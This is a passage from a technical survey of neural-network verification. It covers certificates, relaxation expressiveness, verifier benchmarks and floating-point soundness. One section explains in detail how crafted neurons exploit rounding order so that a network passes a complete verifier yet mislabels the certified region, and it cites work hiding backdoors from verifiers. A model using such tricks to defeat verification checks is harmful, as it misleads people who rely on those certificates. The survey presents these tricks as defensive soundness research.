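For ReLU networks, R is the product of the layers' Euclidean norms times a factor that measures how far the weights are from reference matrices fixed before training. The proof replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list. The product of norms limits how much the replacements can change the output, so a finite set of networks approximates all those that training might have produced. If this set is small, it is unlikely that any network in it fits the training data just by chance.

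The theorem is general, but the bound it gives is usually too large to be useful. For AlexNet, the product of norms alone was about 790,000, and every network satisfies an error bound above 100%. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) also found that bounds of this type can grow with the training set while the actual test error falls.

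The bound also depends on how the network is written. Passing every class score through ten copies of the identity network in sequence leaves predictions and margins unchanged but multiplies the product of norms by 1,024. So the theorem that seems to favour Lipschitz constants is about the product of norms, which is a loose upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

Local certificates support a simpler statistical statement about unseen data. Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 fresh images and certifies 60% of them as correctly classified and robust. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average, we can be 95% confident that the verifier would certify at least 58.7% of all images from the same source. This bound is close to the measured rate, and it holds for any sound verifier and any network.

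The statement holds only if nobody used the 10,000 images to train or tune the network, which rules out many published figures. It also gives only a proportion, so the user has to run the verifier on a new image to find out whether it is in the certified group. With a global Lipschitz constant, the user would need only the network's margin on that image.

### Running time depends on the search

Complete verifiers have a general theorem about running time, but it gives only a weak upper bound of 2^k linear programs for k unstable neurons. Actual searches need far fewer, and the number depends on which neurons the verifier splits, which bounds it computes and when it stops improving them.

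Verifiers often differ in which problems take them longest, which suggests that running time is not mostly a property of the problem. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight complete verifiers with default settings on 79 image classifiers, using about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year. One group of problems concerned the robustness of ReLU networks trained on MNIST, at a max-norm radius of 0.012.

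| Dataset | Verifiers | Problems | Solved by at least one | Solved by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Five on CPUs | 2,500 | 1,913 | 42 |
| MNIST | Three on GPUs | 2,500 | 2,308 | 948 |
| CIFAR-10 | Five on CPUs | 2,500 | 972 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Three on GPUs | 2,500 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

A single weak verifier could produce a small number in the last column, so the table alone is weak evidence. König therefore also measured how many problems each verifier adds to what the others can solve, and concluded that the best ones complement each other strongly. Verifiers also complemented each other in the 2022 competition, where nnenum and PeregriNN had similar results on fully connected networks but each solved many problems that the other could not.

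The fact that different tools solve different problems seems to matter less when developers have tuned one tool to the benchmarks. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the regular problems, so the other tools together could have settled at most another 6%. But tuning also means choosing heuristics. In Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition, the PyRAT team writes that it selects domains and search modes to suit the benchmark, and the NNV team says much the same.

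Li and Nguyen's experiments separate the effect of the search from that of the bounds. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library but choose splits differently. On one set of rewritten convolutional networks, NeuralSAT timed out on many problems that α,β-CROWN solved. On a set of residual networks, α,β-CROWN slowed down a lot on easy problems but did better on medium ones, while NeuralSAT did the opposite.

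Some of the results look arbitrary. α,β-CROWN timed out on several control versions of the residual networks, even though it quickly solved both the originals and the versions with extra unstable neurons. Marabou solved the MNIST control versions about 23% faster than the smaller originals.

The better heuristic can also change with the radius. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) studies properties that compare a network's behaviour on related inputs. At a radius of 1/256 on CIFAR-10, two methods that split neurons in each run separately solved 16 problems each, while SABRE, which splits on the relation between the runs, solved five. At 2/256 they were about equal, and at 3/256 SABRE was ahead. A theorem about running time would have to account for such differences or else cover the worst case, where NP-completeness already makes an efficient algorithm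 unlikely.

### Networks that boxes can certify

The theorems about precision mostly avoid the dependence on representation, because they are about whether some network for a function is easy to analyse rather than about a given network.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that box propagation can in principle be precise enough for certification. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network n that approximates f and for which box propagation gives the minimum and maximum of f on every box in the region to within δ. If f is a margin that stays above some positive number c wherever we want robustness, choosing δ below c gives a network that box propagation can certify there.

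The proof builds the network in pieces:

1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. The function equals its minimum plus the sum of the slices, each of which rises from 0 to δ/2 as f passes through it.
2. Lay a fine grid over the inputs. For each slice, find the grid rectangles on which f is above the slice, and give each one a small network called a bump. A bump is 1 on its rectangle and falls to 0 before the next grid points.
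3. Add up the bumps for a slice and clip the sum at 1, using 1 − ReLU(1 − t).
4. Multiply each clipped sum by δ/2 and add them all to the minimum.

Clipping keeps boxes precise. If B lies inside one of the rectangles, the bump for that rectangle is exactly 1. The other bumps may have loose intervals, but none goes below 0, so the sum is at least 1 and clipping makes it exactly 1. If f stays well below the slice on B, every bump is exactly 0. Only the slices near the minimum and maximum of f on B can cause an error, at most two at each end, so the error is at most δ.

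The paper illustrates this with f(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2], using five slices of height 0.8. On the box [−1, 1], f ranges over [−2, 2], and analyzing the network gives [−2, 1.2], which is within the tolerance of 1.6. The upper bound can be below 2 because it applies to the network, which only approximates f.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to nearly all common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh. The proof needs only a function that rises from one flat level to another. ReLU has no upper level, but ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. Multiplying the input by a large number makes the rise almost a step. Subtracting a shifted copy of that step gives a function that is close to zero outside a chosen interval, and the proof uses such functions in place of the bumps.

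The theorem holds for boxes, so it also holds for tighter relaxations such as CROWN. But the constructions grow exponentially with the size of the input domain. For a 784-pixel image, a grid with ten steps per pixel has 10^784 cells. Nobody could build a network that large, and the proof doesn't establish whether a much smaller one would work.

Lipschitz-constrained networks have a similar theorem. Baader, Mirman and Vechev cite a proof by Anil and colleagues that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a sorting activation can approximate every function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. This theorem is also an existence result, but it covers a narrower class of functions.

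### Three points that boxes can't fully certify

Two years later, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved an apparently opposite result in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. Take three points on a line, with 0 labelled positive and −2 and 2 labelled negative. Differently labelled points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at every radius below 1. But no ReLU network can be certified with interval arithmetic at all three points for every radius below 1.

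A robust classifier f must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so f(−1) = f(1) = 0. Mirman, Baader and Vechev show that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, there is an interval strictly between them on which the bounds from box propagation include that value. They prove this by building the network from basic steps, such as adding two numbers or applying a ReLU, and checking that each step preserves the claim. For f, this result gives an interval inside (−1, 1) on which the bounds include 0, so the certificate fails at some radius below 1.

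A network with two neurons shows how this fits with the approximation theorem. For a number r with 0 ≤ r < 1, let

g(x) = 1 − (ReLU(x − r) + ReLU(−x − r))/(1 − r).

Boxes certify the outer points at every radius below 1, and the point 0 at every radius below (1 + r)/2. When r = 0, g is 1 − |x| and the limit at 0 is 0.5. Raising r to 0.9 raises this limit to 0.95 and the output weights from 1 to 10. The limit can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it.

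Mirman, Baader and Vechev suggest that their result explains why certified training lags so far behind ordinary accuracy. That seems too strong, because the result rules out certifying every radius up to half the distance between the classes, while certified training aims at one fixed radius, which can be much smaller.

Their other theorem applies at fixed radii, but only to networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels. At radius a, where a is at most 1, box propagation can't certify any one-layer network on 2/a + 5 or more of these points (rounding 2/a up). Certification therefore fails from nine points at radius 0.5 and from 25 at radius 0.1, although a one-layer network can be robust on any number of them. A ReLU that switches on as x increases stays on for every later point. In the true function, the slopes of different neurons cancel,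 but box propagation adds their absolute values, so the imprecision accumulates towards the ends of the line. Deeper networks can clip the excess, as the networks constructed for the approximation theorem do.

### Relaxing neurons separately or together

Baader, Müller and colleagues asked which functions have some network on which a given relaxation is exact for every input box. Among piecewise-linear functions of one input, tighter relaxations can be exact for more functions. Boxes can be exact for every monotone function, but not for |x|. Triangles, and linear bounds with a fixed lower slope, can also be exact for every convex function. Constraints that relate several neurons can be exact for all piecewise-linear functions, using networks with a single hidden layer.

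Tighter relaxations are also exact for more of the networks that compute a given function. On [−1, 1], |x| equals both ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and −x + 2·ReLU(x). Linear bounds with lower slope 0 give the exact minimum of 0 for the first expression but only −1 for the second, while the triangle relaxation gives 0 for both. A convex function with k bends can be written as 2^k networks, because the ReLU at each bend can be nonzero either to the left or to the right of it. The triangle relaxation is exact on all of these networks, while linear bounds with lower slope 0 are exact on only one network of a similar form.

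With two inputs, separate relaxation breaks down even for max(x, y). The obvious network is y + ReLU(x − y). On the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle's upper line gives

max(x, y) ≤ y + 0.5·(x − y) + 0.5,

which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1. The convex relaxation barrier limits what triangles can do on a given network. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that, for this function, choosing another network doesn't help either.

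The proof looks at a small region around a point where x = y. If the region is small enough, each neuron of any finite network either never switches between active and inactive there or switches exactly on the line x = y. Merging the switching neurons into one doesn't loosen the triangle bounds, and it leaves the obvious network for max, whose bounds are not exact. The theorem requires exactness on every box, however small, so it doesn't rule out approximating max as closely as we like.

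As on region A, a constraint that uses both inputs removes the gap. On this square, ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, and adding y to both sides gives the exact bound of 1.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that such constraints still have limits. They consider the best possible relaxation that handles one layer at a time, however many neurons it links. Their example takes x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 and computes

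u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5), u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5),

followed by an output of |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which further ReLUs can compute. The true minimum is 1. The hidden values can be (2, 0), when both inputs are −1, or (0, 2), when x2 is 1 instead. Any convex shape that contains both also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output is 0. Later layers can't rule this point out, because a layer-by-layer relaxation has no constraint that connects them back to the inputs. The lower bound is therefore 0 at best.

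Mao and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large. Its size matters less than it might seem, because multiplying the output by 1,000 also multiplies the error by 1,000 without changing any label. More importantly, they prove that some error remains even if the relaxation can span any fixed number of layers, and that the same holds for sigmoid and tanh.

They also show that the best layer-by-layer relaxation becomes exact if one adds a polynomial number of suitably designed neurons that leave the function unchanged, or divides the input region into convex pieces. Rewriting a network can therefore make verification easier as well as harder. ReluSplitter adds neurons that loosen the bounds, while this theorem shows that adding other neurons can remove the looseness completely. But the optimal relaxation of whole layers is itself slow to compute, so the theorem doesn't yield a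 fast verifier.

### From existence to a trained network

These theorems show that accurate networks with simple certificates exist, and they identify which relaxations can be exact for which functions. But most users already have a network and want to know whether a verifier will succeed on it, and the theorems don't settle that.

Converting a trained network into a form that boxes can analyse won't be easy in general. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues study the problem of finding, to within δ, the minimum and maximum output of a network whose output lies between 0 and 1. If δ is at least ½, answering ½ for both is always accurate enough. For any smaller δ, they prove the problem is harder than NP-complete problems, under a standard assumption. An efficient conversion would solve this problem efficiently, because one box pass through the converted network would give the range. So under that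 assumption, no efficient conversion can work for every network, even if the starting network is robust.

Training a new network avoids the conversion, but the existence proofs don't address which networks gradient descent finds. On expressivity alone, Baader, Müller and colleagues' results favour training with tighter relaxations, since more networks have exact bounds under them. In practice, training with boxes has often worked better because the loss is easier to optimise.

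Mirman, Baader and Vechev cite a proof that training on box bounds converges with high probability. The proof applies to very wide networks with one hidden layer and to small enough regions, and it concerns the training examples. It is still closer than the approximation theorems to what a developer needs, because it gives conditions under which a training procedure can be expected to produce certificates.

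## Rounding errors, software bugs and checkable proofs

A certificate is a proof about a network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation, and most verifiers round too. Verifiers are also large programs that can contain bugs. A method that is sound in theory can therefore produce a false certificate.

### How rounding can break a certificate

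Networks often use single-precision numbers, which keep 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The number 2^24 + 1 doesn't fit, and the usual rule rounds it down to 2^24. In single precision, the order of operations therefore matters:

(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0, but (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1.

An attacker can use this to sabotage the network in the running example, m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). The attacker adds three neurons with constant outputs 2^24, 1 and 2^24, and a fourth neuron, s, that adds the first two and subtracts the third, then changes the network's output to m(x) − 3 + 3s. In exact arithmetic s is 1, so the network still computes m, and a complete verifier certifies region A, where m lies between 0.5 and 2.5. But a computer that works from left to right gets s = 0 and outputs m(x) − 3, which is negative on all of region A, so every input in the certified region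 gets the wrong label.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding to build networks that were far less robust than a complete verifier reported. They also hid a backdoor, a trigger that changes a network's answer, and the verifier missed it. A very small change to the weights defeats their attack. In the example above, changing the two large constants independently by one part in a million can move s by more than 30, so the network no longer appears harmless to the verifier. Zombori and colleagues suspected that other numerical attacks were possible.

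Rounding errors can make a verifier wrong even about a network that nobody has tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, took a pretrained network and efficiently found inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims. Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable because they certify a property even when the margin is barely above zero, so a tiny rounding error can change its sign. Incomplete verifiers often have some slack, but Jia and Rinard also constructed networks that made one of them give wrong results. They conclude that a verifier must model rounding accurately or conservatively, both in the network and in its own calculations.

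### Rounding outwards

The standard remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. DeepZ is designed to be sound in floating-point arithmetic, and PyRAT's developers say their tool is too. On the sabotaged network, a single-precision verifier that works from left to right with this rounding would enclose 2^24 + 1 in the interval from 2^24 to 2^24 + 2. It would then compute bounds of 0 and 2 for s and correctly not certify region A.

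However, a verifier that subtracts first gets s = 1 without rounding, so it certifies the region. So does a verifier that uses double precision, which can represent 2^24 + 1 exactly. Outward rounding guarantees that the bounds contain the exact result, but the deployed network may compute a different one. For example, graphics processors split long sums into parts, and different hardware or software may split them differently.

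Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call these two guarantees theoretical and practical soundness. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that practical soundness takes much more computation.

A conservative option is to use a textbook error bound that holds for any order of addition. For a sum of n products in single precision, the error is at most about n · 2^−24 times the sum of the products' absolute values. For s this gives about 6, which is large enough to prevent the false certificate. But a verifier would have to add this allowance at every neuron, which loosens its bounds. The allowance would also be valid only if it were calculated for the deployed network's precision and the software computed an ordinary sum.

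PyRAT's developers said in 2025 that the tool maintained floating-point soundness, but their 2026 description, reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, limits this claim to CPUs. PyRAT entered the 2026 competition on a GPU machine.

### Lipschitz certificates round too

A Lipschitz certificate has the same problem. Rounding makes the output move in small jumps, so a constant that is valid for the exact network may not be valid for the deployed one. Suppose rounding never changes the margin by more than η, and let m̂ be the margin that the computer outputs. One error can raise the margin at x0 and another can lower it at x, so

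m̂(x) ≥ m̂(x0) − L · ‖x − x0‖ − 2η.

The certified radius shrinks from m̂(x0)/L to (m̂(x0) − 2η)/L. The change is negligible if η is one millionth and the margin is 0.5. In the sabotaged network η is 3, so a computed margin of 2.5 gives no certified radius. The correction is a single subtraction, but finding a valid η requires an error analysis of the whole network.

L also has to be a true upper bound after rounding. Power iteration, a common way to compute a matrix's largest singular value, approaches that value from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. Orthogonal layers have a milder version of this problem because computers can store them only approximately. If 50 layers each have a norm of 1.000001 instead of 1, the product is about 1.00005, which is harmless as long as the certificate includes it.

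### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Rounding affected the scoring of the 2025 VNN-COMP. The organisers found that some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another, a problem they had not noticed in earlier competitions. Kaulen and colleagues therefore report two sets of results. In the first, a counterexample counts only if it breaks the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network. In the second, a tolerance of one millionth is allowed.

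Since only a valid counterexample can overturn a claimed proof, accepting more counterexamples can also mean rejecting more proofs.

| Tool | Incorrect results, no tolerance | Incorrect results, tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

All of SobolBox's increase came from safeNLP, the benchmark of small sentence classifiers. NNV's 19 errors were all on the CIFAR-100 networks, where it fell from first place to a score of zero. The stricter scoring had credited NNV with 190 proofs there and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples. The CIFAR-100 benchmark has 200 problems, so at least 19 had counted as both true and false.

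SobolBox and NNV can both return results without a real proof, but PyRAT's two results are harder to judge. A property can be true even if some input comes within a millionth of breaking it, so correct proofs may have been penalised because of the tolerance.

### The 2026 rules

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. A tolerance changes the question, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample only to the relaxed one. For 2026, the organisers fixed the software version used to check counterexamples and ran the check on the CPU of each team's chosen type of machine. The input now has to lie exactly within the specified region. If it does, the output determines which of two classes the counterexample belongs to:

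- If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. It earns full points and can invalidate another tool's proof.
- If the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking the property, the counterexample is "correct with tolerance". It still earns full points but can't invalidate a proof.

For example, the property "m stays above 0.49995" is true on region A of the original running network, because the minimum of m there is 0.5. A tool that proves the property and a tool that submits the point (1, 0), where m is 0.5, would both get full points. A tool that submits (1.000001, 0) would get a penalty, because that point lies outside the region.

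This is fairer to sound verifiers, but it also lets a false proof stand if the only known counterexamples are borderline. The reference run also has rounding errors, so using different software or a different machine could still change how a borderline counterexample is classified.

The new rules seem to have affected NeuralSAT's results. The same version of the tool gave 5 incorrect results in 2025 and 94 in 2026. Of the 94, 86 were on safeNLP, where it had none the year before. The exact check on inputs is a plausible cause, but the organisers also introduced a new file format in 2026.

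The published totals count false proofs and invalid counterexamples together. An invalid counterexample is easy to detect by running the network, but a false proof can lead someone to trust an unsafe network. Agate's 955 incorrect results are weak evidence that its proofs are wrong, because the bug in its counterexamples caused many of them.

### SoundnessBench

A false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench to address this, with planted counterexamples that are meant to be hard for gradient-based attacks to find. Many verifiers run such an attack first, and if it succeeded, they would return the counterexample without running the bound computation that might contain a bug.

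In 2025 all 50 problems had counterexamples, so any reported proof was wrong. α,β-CROWN refuted all 50. NeuralSAT refuted 30 but reported proofs for 12, and CORA reported proofs for 18. These false proofs all counted as incorrect with the tolerance, but both tools received points for them without it, presumably because no submitted counterexample passed the exact check. The organisers had not used the known answers for scoring, but Kaulen and colleagues say they will explore doing so.

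The 2026 version adds a network with shortcut connections and has 60 problems, only some of which have planted counterexamples, so a tool can no longer assume that every property is false. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT and CORA each received credit for 14 proofs. CORA had no incorrect results this time, α,β-CROWN had one and NeuralSAT had eight. These tests can reveal unsoundness but can't prove that a verifier is sound. The networks also use only standard layers, so the tests would not reveal bugs in the handling of attention, for example.

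### Proofs that another program can check

VNN-COMP requires a tool that reports a counterexample to supply the input, which anyone can test, but it doesn't yet require similar evidence when a tool reports that a property holds. Komendantskaya (2025) explains in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that verifying the verifier isn't a practical alternative because a mature tool is a complex library that runs on several platforms. Developers of SMT solvers faced the same problem and had their solvers output proofs for a separate checker. This helps only if the checker is much simpler than the solver and people have strong reasons to trust it.

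For a ReLU network, the proof can be a tree. Each branching point splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases, and each leaf contains a short argument that its case has no solution. The leaf arguments use Farkas' lemma, which says that a system of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b has no solution exactly when there are nonnegative weights w with

wᵀA = 0 and wᵀb < 0.

Multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding the results then gives 0 ≤ a negative number, which is impossible. The solver has to search for the weights, but the checker only needs to multiply and add.

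On region A, a counterexample to the original network needs y1 + y2 ≥ 2.5, where y1 and y2 are the outputs of the two ReLUs. The proof has three leaves:

| Case | Facts to combine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | y1 = 0 and y2 ≤ 2 | y1 + y2 ≤ 2 |
| First active, second inactive | y1 ≤ 2 and y2 = 0 | y1 + y2 ≤ 2 |
| Both active | y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = x1 − x2, and twice x1 ≤ 1 | y1 + y2 ≤ 2 |

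Adding the requirement y1 + y2 ≥ 2.5 gives the contradiction 2.5 ≤ 2 at every leaf. The checker must also confirm that the leaves cover all the cases. The bounds y1 ≤ 2 and y2 ≤ 2 also rely on the rule that if a ReLU's input is at most 2, so is its output.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proofs of this kind to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, Marabou could produce a proof in almost all cases with little extra running time. Larger problems may need very large proofs, because each leaf of the search tree needs its own argument and β-CROWN's searches can have hundreds of thousands of branches.

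The first Marabou checker was written in C++ and could have bugs and rounding errors of its own. Komendantskaya describes how Desmartin and colleagues replaced it with one written in Imandra, a theorem prover that calculates with exact numbers. They could run the checker and prove it correct in the same language. This was the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

Two papers from 2025 describe ways to make such proofs more widely usable. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, propose a common format, based on trees of neuron states, in which different verifiers can write their proofs. Elboher and colleagues, in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, produce proofs for verifiers that analyse a smaller network in place of the original. Each proof has two parts, one about the smaller network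 and one showing that this network covers everything the original can do.

An exact checker prevents the verifier's rounding errors from making an invalid proof pass, but the proof still covers only the network as computed in exact arithmetic. A correct proof for the sabotaged network would pass the check, even though the deployed version mislabels the whole region.

Certifying a network may be only one step in proving a larger system safe. Komendantskaya gives the example of a car whose network controls its braking. The safety requirement concerns distances and speeds, but the network's inputs are rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, so someone has to prove that the property verified for the network implies the requirement for the car. A language called Vehicle translates one specification both into queries for the verifier Marabou and into Agda, a proof assistant in which users can write the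 rest of the argument. When Komendantskaya wrote, Vehicle supported no other verifier or proof assistant for this purpose.

### Checking abstract transformers automatically

Another approach is to check a verifier's rules once, instead of checking a proof for every input. Designers of abstract transformers usually prove them sound by hand. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) automates this with a tool called ProveSound. The user writes the rules in a small language, ConstraintFlow, in which the main rules of DeepPoly take about 20 lines. ProveSound then uses an SMT solver to check whether any values satisfy the constraints before an operation but violate the new constraints after it.

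Suppose a programmer forgets the −l in an unstable ReLU's upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), and writes u·z/(u − l). For l = −2 and u = 2, the upper bound becomes 0.5·z. The solver could then return z = 2 as a counterexample, because the ReLU outputs 2 there but the faulty rule allows at most 1. With the correct line, the solver would find no counterexample for any l below 0 and u above 0.

Covering every possible network is hard because a DeepPoly bound can refer to neurons anywhere in the network. ProveSound uses a "symbolic" network that represents every part of a real network to which a rule could apply. The resulting proof covers networks with any number of layers and doesn't depend on the order in which the verifier visits the neurons.

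The proof covers the rules as written in ConstraintFlow, but not the code of auto_LiRPA or other large libraries that people use, so a programming error there could still produce a false certificate. ACT, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, tests its code more directly by running the network on sampled inputs and checking that the values stay within the computed bounds. This can catch both programming errors and rounding errors, but only if a sample reveals them.
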